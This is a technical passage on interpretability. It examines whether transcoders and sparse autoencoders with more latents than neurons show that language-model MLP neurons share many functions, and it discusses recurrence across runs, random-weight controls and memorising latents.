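A convincing test would have two requirements. First, the layer must compute the function itself, for example by detecting a phrase with lower error than a linear probe on its input. Second, several neurons must compute the function jointly, so that removing any one of them weakens the readout and the group separates the phrase from everything else. The "social security" neurons meet the second requirement. Running the same search in a network with random weights would show how much of this comes from training.

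The same neurons would also have to serve other functions, each with its own readout. This distinguishes a codeword from a merged neuron that responds to "A or B". One layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has 8,192 neurons, so showing that functions outnumber neurons would require finding such readouts for more than 8,192 functions, about 390 times as many as the study's 21 phrases. The experimenter should also test all the readouts on the same inputs, so that the limit on total R² applies.

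If functions A and B share some neurons, the readout of A should get worse when B is also active, and by more than when an equally strong function C, which shares no neurons with A, is active. This would be the most telling evidence of sharing, but few of the neuron-level results above allow the comparison. Results on two-token phrases do not, because a text never ends in two such phrases at once, so the absence of errors on them in ordinary text does not show that they have dedicated neurons.

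An intervention could create the missing case. Researchers could choose three other phrases that each strongly activate a different one of the three "social security" neurons. They would record the activation each phrase causes in its neuron, then add all three activations to the layer at once on a text that contains none of the phrases. If later layers read the three neurons as a codeword, the model should behave as though it had just read "social security", perhaps by raising the probability of "number" or "benefits" as the next word. Adding the same amount of activity to three other neurons in the layer should not have this effect.

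## What do transcoders with more latents than neurons show?

Transcoders can predict much of an MLP layer's output using a few dozen active units from a dictionary many times larger than the layer. We would expect this if the layer's neurons shared many functions, but a large dictionary can also describe a layer whose neurons share none, or even a layer that computes nothing nonlinear. The method's main attraction is its coverage, since a transcoder finds thousands of units at a time on its own, without depending on a short list of phrases.

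### How a transcoder works

A transcoder is a wide network with a single hidden layer that imitates one MLP layer of a language model. It receives the same input x as that layer and predicts the layer's output. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use this form:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

The entries of z are the latents. The encoder, W_enc, gives each latent a direction in the input, and b_enc gives it a threshold, so a latent is active only when the input lies far enough along its direction. The decoder, W_dec, gives each latent a direction in the output. The prediction ŷ adds up the output directions of the active latents, each scaled by the latent's activation, plus a constant. With N latents, training minimises

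‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N).

The squared distance measures how far the prediction is from the layer's true output. The sum penalizes activity, so a latent stays at zero unless it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Some newer transcoders drop the penalty and keep only the k most active latents on each token.

A sparse autoencoder uses the same two equations, but it reconstructs the activation vector it receives. It can show which directions the activations contain, but not how the network got from one layer to the next. A transcoder has to reproduce what the layer does to its input, including the nonlinearity, so Shi and colleagues class transcoders as functional replacements, separately from dictionaries that reconstruct activations. The difference also matters for tracing circuits because, as Dunefsky and colleagues point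 out, a typical autoencoder latent combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, whereas a transcoder latent has one encoder direction and one decoder direction.

### Three latents for two neurons

In a small example, a layer has three inputs, a, b and c. Each is usually 0 and otherwise takes a value between 0 and 3. The layer has two neurons, which are also its output:

neuron 1 = ReLU(a + c − 1)

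neuron 2 = ReLU(b + c − 1)

A transcoder describes this layer with three latents, A = ReLU(a − 1), B = ReLU(b − 1) and C = ReLU(c − 1). Their output directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so latent C writes to both neurons.

| Inputs (a, b, c) | Neurons | Latents (A, B, C) | Transcoder's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (2, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
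| (0, 2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 0, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 0, 2) | (3, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 1) |

The prediction is exact when only one input is on. It fails in the last row, where a and c are both on, because neuron 1 applies its threshold once to their sum, while the latents apply theirs separately. If the inputs are sparse, such cases are rare, and three latents describe two neurons well.

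But the transcoder did not need three latents to be accurate. A dictionary with two latents could copy the two neurons without error, and would only be less sparse, because two latents would be active when c is on alone. Suppose that each input is on with probability p, always with value 2, and that the loss adds a penalty λ for each active latent. This penalty alone gives the dictionary with three latents the lower loss whenever λ is above 2p/(1 − 2p), which is about 0.02 for p = 0.01.

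In real networks too, a layer of d ReLU neurons is itself a transcoder with d latents and no error. A larger dictionary is therefore needed only to stay accurate with few latents active on each input.

### Sizes and errors

Dunefsky and colleagues gave their transcoders 32 latents for every dimension of the residual stream. For Pythia-410M, that makes 32,768 latents, or eight for each of the 4,096 neurons in an MLP layer. With the transcoder in place of layer 15, the model's loss was 3.35 nats, against 3.36 with a sparse autoencoder that had slightly more active latents. The transcoder therefore did at least as well on this measure, although it also had to approximate the nonlinearity. Judging how good 3.35 nats is requires the loss of the intact model and the loss with the layer removed.

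Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLP layers of a model at once. Their cross-layer transcoder has latents at every layer, and each latent can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is

ŷ^ℓ = W^(1→ℓ) z¹ + W^(2→ℓ) z² + … + W^(ℓ→ℓ) z^ℓ,

where z¹ holds the latents that read the input of layer 1, and so on. They used a penalty that levels off as a latent's activation grows, so it charges mostly for the number of active latents rather than for their size.

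| Model | Neurons per layer | Latents | Active latents per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, layer 15 (Dunefsky and colleagues) | 4,096 | 32,768 | 44 | Loss of 3.35 nats with this layer replaced |
| 18-layer model (Ameisen and colleagues) | Unknown | 10 million over 17 layers | 88 | 11.5 percent reconstruction error; same top token as the original on about half of the test prompts |
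| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Ameisen and colleagues) | Unknown | 30 million over all layers | 235 | 21.7 percent reconstruction error |

Both cross-layer dictionaries were trained on Anthropic's own models, so one can only estimate the number of latents per neuron. The dictionary for the 18-layer model has ten million latents over 17 layers, or about 588,000 per layer. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the 18-layer model as small, so its dictionary almost certainly has many times more latents than the model has neurons. With so many latents, the average one is active on only about one token in 114,000, compared with about one in 750 in Pythia-410M.

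Ameisen and colleagues deliberately chose hard test prompts for the 18-layer model, keeping only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Errors also compound, because each replaced layer receives an input that the earlier replacements have distorted. If each of the 17 replacements independently changed the top token on 4 percent of prompts, about half of the predictions would change. *DifFRACT* (2026), which replaces all 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders, gives the same reason for warning that good scores in each block do not establish a good replacement for the whole.

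To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the transcoder missed as an error term, so that the output matches the model's exactly. The size of these terms shows how much remains unexplained. In a graph for one representative prompt of ordinary text, 61 percent of the influence on the output traced back to input tokens rather than error terms. With separate transcoders for each layer, the share was 37 percent. On a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters, nearly everything on the scrambled tokens was error, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

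### From many latents to shared neurons

The case for shared neurons starts from two descriptions of the same output. The layer adds up its d neurons, each with an activation nⱼ and an output direction oⱼ. The transcoder adds up its N latents, each with an activation zᵢ and an output direction uᵢ:

n₁o₁ + … + n_d o_d ≈ z₁u₁ + … + z_N u_N.

If each latent is a separate function that the layer evaluates, the neurons have to produce all of them. In Pythia-410M there are eight latents per neuron, so the average neuron must contribute to at least eight functions. If each function used five neurons, as in some of the toy networks, the average neuron would contribute to 40.

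Ameisen and colleagues also tried to describe the layers with the neurons themselves, setting all neurons below a threshold to zero. Both kinds of transcoder clearly beat this baseline on reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability at every threshold. In the 18-layer model, larger dictionaries also had lower error than smaller ones at about the same number of active latents. If a dictionary many times larger than a layer can describe it both sparsely and accurately, but the layer's own neurons cannot, the natural explanation is that the neurons mix functions that the dictionary separates.

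This conclusion follows only if the latents are nonlinear functions that the layer itself evaluates, they differ from one another and from single neurons, and the transcoder describes the layer accurately enough for its latents to be meaningful.

### Do the latents belong to the layer?

A transcoder can produce more latents than neurons even for a layer that computes nothing new and only passes on the features it receives. The earlier example of storage in superposition kept two rare features in one dimension, as h = f₁ − f₂. Suppose a layer receives h and outputs 3h, which involves no nonlinearity. A transcoder can describe this layer with two latents, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), whose output weights are 3 and −3. The description is exact, at most one latent is active at a time, and each latent stands for one feature.

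If a layer only rotates m sparse features that are in superposition in its input, a transcoder may still learn a latent for each one, and m can be much larger than the number of neurons. The latents have to undo the superposition before they can predict the output, whether or not the layer does anything nonlinear. So some of the latents in a large dictionary may correspond to features already present in the input rather than functions the layer computes.

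Some transcoders include a linear bypass, also called a skip connection, which removes part of this problem:

ŷ = W_dec z + W_skip x + b_dec.

In the example, setting the bypass weight to 3 reproduces the layer without using any latents. W_skip can carry the linear part of the layer's computation without adding to latent activity, so the remaining latents are better candidates for computed functions. The bypass is an imperfect control because it only captures behaviour that is linear over all inputs. A neuron that is off for most inputs and nearly linear for the rest would still need latents.

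The latents are also computed from the layer's input rather than from its neurons. In the example with two neurons, the neurons have the same activations, (1, 1), when c is on alone and when a and b are on together. No later layer could distinguish these two cases using the neurons, but the latents separate them perfectly. An active latent therefore does not provide even the lowest grade of evidence, that a probe can read the function from the layer's activations.

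One could test this by training a linear probe to predict each latent from the neuron activations, and a matching probe to predict it from the layer's input. The variance-counting limit applies here too, so in Pythia-410M the R² values for 32,768 uncorrelated latents could sum to at most 4,096, an average of 0.125. As with the pairwise ANDs, a threshold could still separate the cases well even if R² is low, so the test should also measure classification errors.

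Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object more generally that a transcoder approximates a layer with functions of a different form from the layer's own, which makes it hard to relate them to the weights and nonlinearities that do the computing. They instead split each weight matrix into pieces, each the product of a column vector and a row vector. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and they can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns. Training favours pieces of which only a few matter on any input, so that the rest can be removed in any combination. On a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, this gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders did. Counting these pieces would come closer to counting the network's computations than counting latents would, though each piece of an MLP's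 input weights still acts through neurons that it shares with other pieces.

### Latents that copy neurons

A latent that merely copies one neuron is not evidence of sharing. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that such copies are common. They counted a latent as a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely matched those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. They treated each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations.

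In 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron copies made up about half of the active latents in late layers. In the Gemma 3 family, their share of late-layer activity rose from 58 percent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83 percent in the 27-billion-parameter model. The transcoders for these models were all the same size, but the larger models had more neurons to copy, leaving fewer latents for anything else. In early layers of the models examined, copies made up almost none of the activity.

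They also trained transcoders of increasing size on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons, with 64 latents active on each token. The table shows how many latents had a close match in a second training run, how many copy a neuron, and how many do both. The last column is the number that had a close match but don't copy a neuron.

| Latents | Recur in another run | Copy a neuron | Recur and copy a neuron | Recur but copy no neuron |
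|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of latents that recur. With a million latents, 2 percent of the dictionary recurred, or about two latents per neuron. We would expect the recurring part to grow much faster if dictionary size measured how many functions the layer computes. Experimenters also choose the dictionary size. For instance, the transcoders for the Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) all have 163,840 latents, which is 17 per neuron in the model with 4 billion parameters and fewer in larger ones.

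Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron copies recur reliably between runs. Their counts support this for the smallest dictionary, where copies make up more than three quarters of the recurring latents, but in the largest, more than half of the recurring latents match no neuron. These 11,500 latents slightly outnumber the layer's neurons and are the best candidates in the table for functions that several neurons compute together. However, they are rarely active, accounting for only about 3 percent of all latent activity. Some may be fragments of a single function, since large dictionaries tend to split features into narrower ones.

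### Phrases again

The clearest sign of sharing in this work comes from detecting two-word phrases, the same kind of function that overlapped in the Pythia neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 phrases from web text and found the latent and the neuron that best detected each one. They then checked whether the text that activated each unit most strongly contained the phrase. The text contained the phrase in 75.6 percent of cases for latents and almost none for neurons, even though the chosen neurons separated the test examples with an average AUROC of 0.988.

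As with the Pythia neurons, the two results are compatible because the phrases are rare in ordinary text. The transcoder has latents dedicated to the phrases, and a latent lowers the loss only if the layer's output contains something in that latent's direction when the phrase occurs. The layer therefore adds something fairly consistent for the phrase, although no single neuron is dedicated to it. Whether the layer detects the phrase itself or only passes on a detection from earlier layers remains open.

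Results from a mixture-of-experts model hint that the shortage of neurons matters. Such a model has many separate MLPs but sends each token through only a few of them, so it has far more neurons in total than an ordinary model that uses similar compute per token. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the best neuron passed the phrase test for 20.1 percent of the phrases. Some phrases seem to get their own neurons when more are available, as the toy models would suggest, although the architecture may matter in other ways.

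Shabalin and Piotrowski changed the training so that the latents that don't copy neurons became sparse combinations of neurons, and the reconstruction got only slightly worse. These latents look like codewords, but the ordinary transcoder, whose latents need not be sparse combinations of neurons, fitted the output about as well. The reconstruction loss is therefore not evidence for one account over the other.

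### How much does the account leave out?

Transcoders leave out a noticeable part of the layer's output, and it isn't clear that this part matters to the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the reconstruction error and how much replacing the layer's output changed the model's next-token probabilities. Keeping only the most active neurons of Gemma 3 4B did badly on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had found for other models. The reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average output.

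They then added one trained linear map to correct the pruned layer's output. With this correction, the predictions came closer to the original model's than with transcoders, although the reconstruction error remained much higher. The pattern held in other models. The pruned neurons and a linear map can therefore reproduce the model's predictions without a larger dictionary, which weakens the comparison that made sharing the natural explanation. However, they trained the correction partly to match the original predictions, which is not part of the usual transcoder loss.

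Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily one can tell the texts that activate a neuron or latent from other texts. The strongest activations of neurons scored about as well as those of latents, but weaker ones scored clearly worse. In the same model, latents that copy a neuron were active only about a third as often as the neuron itself. We would expect both results if a neuron has one main function and also contributes weakly to many others, but also if the weak activations were mostly noise.

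Even a cross-layer transcoder with a small error would not show how many functions each layer computes, because a latent at an early layer can write to all later layers and so stand in for neurons in many of them. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model continues an analogy about Zagreb and Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven steps through Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into latents at the first layer, which made the circuit easier to read. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that a cross-layer transcoder can also match the output while misrepresenting the steps that produce it.

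Average error is a poor guide to rare latents, which matter most for the count. Suppose 44 latents are active per token, as in Pythia-410M, with equal strength and perpendicular output directions. Each then accounts for 1/44, or 2.3 percent, of the output's variation on that token. If 100,000 functions each matter on only one token in 100,000, then on average one of them is active per token, and a transcoder that ignored them all would lose only 2.3 percent of the variation. A transcoder with an error of 10 percent could be missing about 440,000 such functions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that something like this happens in their dictionaries, which they think are too small to have a latent for every concept the model represents. Low error is also weak evidence that any particular rare latent is right, because removing or garbling it would barely change the average.

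## Does a large dictionary count the functions that a layer computes?

The number of latents in a dictionary is not a count of the functions that a layer computes. Experimenters choose that number, and they can fit an equally large dictionary to a network with random weights. A latent also may not correspond to a single function of the layer. It may represent a combination of two features, part of a larger feature, a feature that the layer only passes on, or a passage repeated in the training text. Dictionaries are still a good way to find functions worth testing.

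### Splitting and absorption

If a layer computed a fixed set of functions, a dictionary should stop improving once it had a latent for each, and its latents should not break down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) found otherwise on both points. Inserting some latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one improved it, so the smaller one had been missing something. Leask also trained another sparse autoencoder on a dictionary's decoder directions and found that the dictionary's latents were often combinations of latents from a smaller dictionary. Small dictionaries therefore give too low a count and large ones too high a count, and nothing identifies a size in between as correct.

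The sparsity penalty explains why dictionaries learn latents for combinations of features. Suppose a layer writes direction u when the text is about France, v when it is about wine, and u + v when it is about both. A dictionary with one latent per feature has two active latents on text about French wine. Adding a latent with direction u + v reduces this to one without reducing accuracy, so the penalty favors it even though the layer computes nothing extra for the combination. With 50 countries and 40 products, 90 features could become 2,000 latents for pairs.

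Comparing the layer's output on French wine with u + v shows whether the layer computes the combination. Any difference is an interaction vector like the one that made XORs readable from LLaMA-2-13B. If there is no difference, the latent only shortens the description.

Absorption doesn't change the number of latents, but it changes what they mean. Suppose one latent is active on words that begin with "s" and another on the word "short", so both are active on "short". If the direction of the "short" latent also includes the part for an initial "s", the general latent can stay off for that word, which again saves one active latent. The general latent then means "begins with s, unless the word is short", which the layer is unlikely to compute. Chanin and colleagues described absorption, and Bereska and colleagues, who tie their encoder and decoder weights, note that this can prevent it.

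Dictionaries also depend on their random starting weights, which is why only some latents of the Gemma 3 4B transcoders recurred in a second training run. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same method can be applied here. If two runs each drew n latents at random from a fixed pool of functions, and r appeared in both, the pool would contain about n²/r functions. For the dictionary of 32,000 latents, of which 9,800 recurred, the estimate is about 104,000 functions. For the dictionary of a million, of which 22,000 recurred, it is 45 million. The estimate grows more than 400-fold while the dictionary grows about 30-fold. Either the latents do not come from a fixed pool, or the pool holds so many rare functions that a million latents include only a small fraction of them.

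### One feature, many latents

Some features have more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points in order around a circle, with a separate circle for each. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

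A dictionary could represent a point on a circle exactly with four latents, one for each direction along two axes. However, two of them would be active at a time, and the sparsity penalty discourages that. Engels and colleagues argue that training instead produces many latents that point in different directions within the same plane, each covering a small arc. If n latents divide a circle evenly and only the nearest one is active, the share of the squared length that the dictionary misses is on average about

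π²/(3n²).

An error of 1 percent then requires 18 latents, and an error of 0.1 percent requires 57. The number of latents for this one feature depends entirely on the accuracy the experimenter chooses.

The days of the week also show that the count depends on what one calls a feature. Seven latents, one per day, describe seven points on a circle exactly. One could count these as seven features stored in superposition in two dimensions, much like the features that Gurnee and colleagues placed around a circle, or as a single two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues prefer to count a single feature because Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to add days and months.

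Their search method could partly correct the count. It groups latents with similar decoder directions and examines each group as a whole, so one could count groups instead of latents. The number of groups would depend on how similar two directions must be to be grouped together.

### Dictionaries for networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. Some copies had the models' starting weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. A further control replaced the embedding of each token occurrence with fresh random noise.

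They scored the latents by automatic interpretability, in which a language model writes a description of each latent from text that activates it, then uses the description to judge whether marked tokens activate the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random copies scored lower than the trained ones, in line with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer transformers.

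A random network can produce sparse latents because text is already sparse. If a layer's input is x = Dz, where z holds a few active features and D holds their directions, multiplying by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same active features along new directions. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also passed dense Gaussian noise through a small random MLP, and dictionaries described the output about as sparsely as they did when the inputs were sparse. Random neurons may therefore create some of the sparse structure that a dictionary finds.

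One measure, how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens, did separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues found that this spread increased with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones, where most latents responded to one token or a few. Dictionaries for trained models therefore contain something that training produced and that the average scores did not reflect.

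Borobia and colleagues found another difference, using their measure of the interference that remains under the best linear readout. All 40 released matrices they examined, 24 sparse autoencoder decoders and 16 sets of MLP output weights, had more interference than random directions of the same shape. The interference was between 1.0055 and 1.2018 times the theoretical minimum. When the researchers trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised copy of a model, the ratio fell to between 1.0038 and 1.0065 in all 10 layers they compared. The excess therefore comes from what the model learned, but it measures how unevenly the directions share the space, not how many functions the layer computes.

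These results concern dictionaries for activations, so they apply to transcoders only by analogy. They also do not show that the latents of a random network are meaningless, since Hänni and colleagues proved that a random layer makes many nonlinear functions readable. But trained and random networks have the same number of latents, so that number alone cannot meet the second grade of evidence, which requires a trained network to do better than a random one.

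### Directions that stay close to their starting values

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but restricted what the dictionary could learn. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder directions at random values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting value had to stay at 0.8 or above.

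| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (160 active latents) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automatic interpretability (160 active) | 0.90 | 0.88 | not given | about 30 percent of latents above 0.7 |
| Classifying texts with one latent (225 active) | 0.70 | not given | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing (160 or more active) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

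The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's output without altering others, for example switching Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French.

The soft-frozen dictionaries come close to the trained ones on every measure the table gives for them, but their directions are less random than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any feature at right angles to that value. By a rough calculation, the best of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 to a given feature, so the soft-frozen latents could learn to match features much more closely than random directions would. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in ordinary training, where small adjustments to the starting directions greatly reduce the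 loss.

The fully frozen dictionaries are the stricter control, and they do clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. But a frozen decoder classifies texts from a single latent as well as a trained one does. With so many latents, some will match a given concept by chance, so anyone who counts latents by finding one for each phrase or topic would need to subtract the number of matches found in a frozen dictionary.

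Korznikov and colleagues did not run these controls on transcoders and do not claim that the gaps would be the same there.

### What the reconstruction error leaves open

Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on synthetic data with a known number of features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. The dictionaries also had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time.

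When every feature was equally common, three of the four dictionary designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost no features. One matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, which keeps exactly the 20 most active latents on each input, recovered 99.9 percent of the features.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained 71 percent of the variance, but the strict design recovered 43 percent of the features, while the others recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of which were among the most common. Two dictionaries with the same reconstruction score could therefore differ widely in how many features they recovered, with about 250 in one and nearly 1,400 in the other.

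The most frequently active 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all activity, and the rarest 57 percent account for only about 1.4 percent. This supports the earlier estimate of how many rare functions a small transcoder error could hide.

The unexplained variance is also a poor guide to how many functions the dictionary is missing. The strict design failed to recover roughly the rarest 57 percent of the features, but these can account for only about 1.4 of the 29 percentage points of unexplained variance. The rest must come from features that the dictionary found but whose directions or values it got slightly wrong.

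### Features that only pass through the layer

The layer that tripled its input in the previous section passed its features on exactly. A neuron with a threshold can do nearly the same. Suppose that a feature f is off on 99 percent of inputs and otherwise takes a value spread evenly between 1 and 3. A neuron in the layer outputs

ReLU(f − 0.5).

This neuron only subtracts a constant whenever f is on. The line 0.77f already explains about 99 percent of the output's variance, so a later layer could have obtained nearly the same information from the layer's input. Yet a transcoder reproduces the neuron exactly with one latent, so the latent looks like a function that the layer computes.

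By contrast, a neuron might compute the AND of two independent features that are each on 1 percent of the time. The best weighted sum of the two features explains only about 2 percent of the variance of the AND, because when one feature is on, the other is nearly always off. In this case the layer has computed something that a weighted sum of the features could not closely approximate in squared error.

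A linear bypass separates the two cases. It contributes 0.77f without any active latent, so a latent for the first neuron could recover only the remaining 1 percent or so of the variance, which would rarely justify the sparsity penalty. The AND would still need a latent. Comparing two transcoders with the same sparsity and error, one with a bypass and one without, would show roughly how many latents only describe features that the layer passes on.

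There is no sharp boundary between passing a feature on and computing a new one. If f is instead spread evenly between 0 and 3 when it is on, and the threshold is 1, the best linear fit explains about 91 percent of the latent's variance. Whether to count this latent depends on a cutoff the experimenter has to choose.

### Connections between input and output latents

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined what an MLP layer does to its features in another way. They trained two sparse autoencoders together, one on the layer's input and one on its output, and measured how strongly each output latent responds to a small change in each input latent. These slopes form the Jacobian. Only 32 latents are active on each side, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries matter for any token. Adding the absolute values of these entries to the loss favours latents with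 few connections.

In Pythia-410M and smaller models, this made the connections much sparser than those between two ordinary sparse autoencoders, with only slightly worse reconstruction. The connections were also much sparser in the trained models than in copies with random weights, so training seems to make each output feature depend on few input features. Farnik and colleagues also report that the layer is approximately linear when described in terms of these latents.

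Sparse connections are not evidence that a layer computes new functions, because a layer that only passed features on would have the sparsest connections possible, with each output latent connected to one input latent. Such a layer would also be exactly linear, so the finding of near-linearity supports the objection that many output latents are features the layer passes on, or weighted sums of them. The comparison with random weights does not remove this objection, because training could have improved how the layer passes features on as well as how it combines them.

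Comparing the slopes across inputs could still provide a test for new functions. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5), where a and b are each 0 or 1. When both are 1, the neuron's output changes one for one with a. When only a is 1, the neuron is inactive, and a small change in a has no effect. The slope with respect to a thus depends on b, whereas a feature that the layer only passes along has the same slope on every input where it is active. Counting only the output latents whose slopes change with other latents would give a better estimate of how many combinations the layer computes than counting all latents.

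Farnik and colleagues distinguish their method from a transcoder, in which a latent indicates that the MLP does something related to a concept. Their method uses pairs of connected latents to identify the input features from which the layer produces a particular output feature.

### A transcoder that computes something else

A transcoder can also match a layer's output by a mechanism that the layer does not use. Olah (2025) gives a small example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that he asks readers to treat like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The layer computes the absolute value of each input with two ReLU neurons, as in the network of Elhage and colleagues, but it has enough neurons for all the inputs. Transcoders trained on this layer found the right latents, one for the positive values and one for the negative values of each input.

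Olah then made 5 percent of the training examples identical, with 1 for the first three inputs and 0 for the others. The transcoder learned an additional latent for this repeated example. The layer treats this example like any other input, so the latent corresponds to nothing in the network.

The extra latent lowers the sparsity penalty because it can replace the three latents that the correct solution activates for the repeated example. It computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to the first three outputs. For the repeated example the sum is 3, so each of these outputs is correctly 1. If only one or two of the three inputs equal 1, the extra latent is off. The ordinary latents for the three inputs need slightly different encoder directions so that they are off for the repeated example.

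Suppose the third input drops from 1 to 0.9. The layer returns 1, 1 and 0.9, but the memorising latent returns 0.9 for all three. The latent makes the output for x₁ depend on x₃, although the layer computes the two outputs independently. This mistake would barely raise the error measured on the training distribution, because the exact repeated example is far more common there than inputs close to it. Olah found that whether such latents form depends on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty. Web text contains many repeated passages, such as licences and page footers, so a large transcoder could have many such latents.

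Olah suggests penalising the difference between the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder, which can be estimated with little compute by multiplying both Jacobians by a random vector. In the toy example, the penalty removed the memorising latent, but the latents for the three inputs remained slightly inaccurate.

Superposition makes this remedy harder to apply. If a feature is spread over 10 neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the layer's Jacobian to have one strong direction of response and nine weak ones when only that feature is active. He does not want the transcoder to reproduce the weak ones, because they are side effects of sharing neurons. But the experimenter then has to tolerate small mismatches in the part of the Jacobian that sharing affects, and cannot easily tell whether a mismatch comes from sharing or from a small error in the transcoder's mechanism.

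### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues tried to obtain a count that depends less on the size of the dictionary. They calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs and then the entropy of these shares:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … ), F = eᴴ.

F is the effective number of features. Four equally active latents give F = 4. If one of them accounts for 97 percent of the activity and the others for 1 percent each, F is about 1.2. The degree of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

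Bereska and colleagues checked the measure F on 100 toy networks that store 20 features in 5 neurons. The values from trained dictionaries had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed directly from the networks' weights. In another toy task, with a limited number of meaningful features, F levelled off as the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the number of neurons if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak. When they compressed small transformers that reverse or sort sequences, F never rose above the number of dimensions, which indicates no superposition. Further compression lowered F, and eventually the models stopped working. They attribute the absence of superposition to the lack of sparse inputs in these tasks.

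In the second MLP layer of Pythia-70M (MLP 1, counting from zero), 21,000 latents were active. The text gives F as 5,600, but a figure caption gives it as 10,000, stated as 20 times the number of neurons. The layer has 2,048 neurons, so the two values are only about 2.7 and 4.9 times that number. The factor of 20 matches the 512 dimensions of the layer's output.

F can overcount or undercount the functions a layer computes. If every latent splits into two equally active halves, F doubles although the layer has not changed. Rare latents add little to F. If 100 latents share 99 percent of the activity equally and 10,000 rare ones share the remaining 1 percent, F is only about 111. Functions such as recognising particular phrases or names, which are the most likely to share neurons, would therefore barely be counted.

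Bereska and colleagues state that F describes the variety of signals in a layer, not the number of distinct computations. They also assume that features correspond to single directions and contribute independently, which the circles for days and months contradict. They recommend comparing F between networks measured with the same dictionary settings rather than interpreting its absolute value. The measure is therefore better suited to testing, for example, whether dropout reduces superposition than to testing whether a layer computes more functions than it has neurons.

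### Which part of the argument survives

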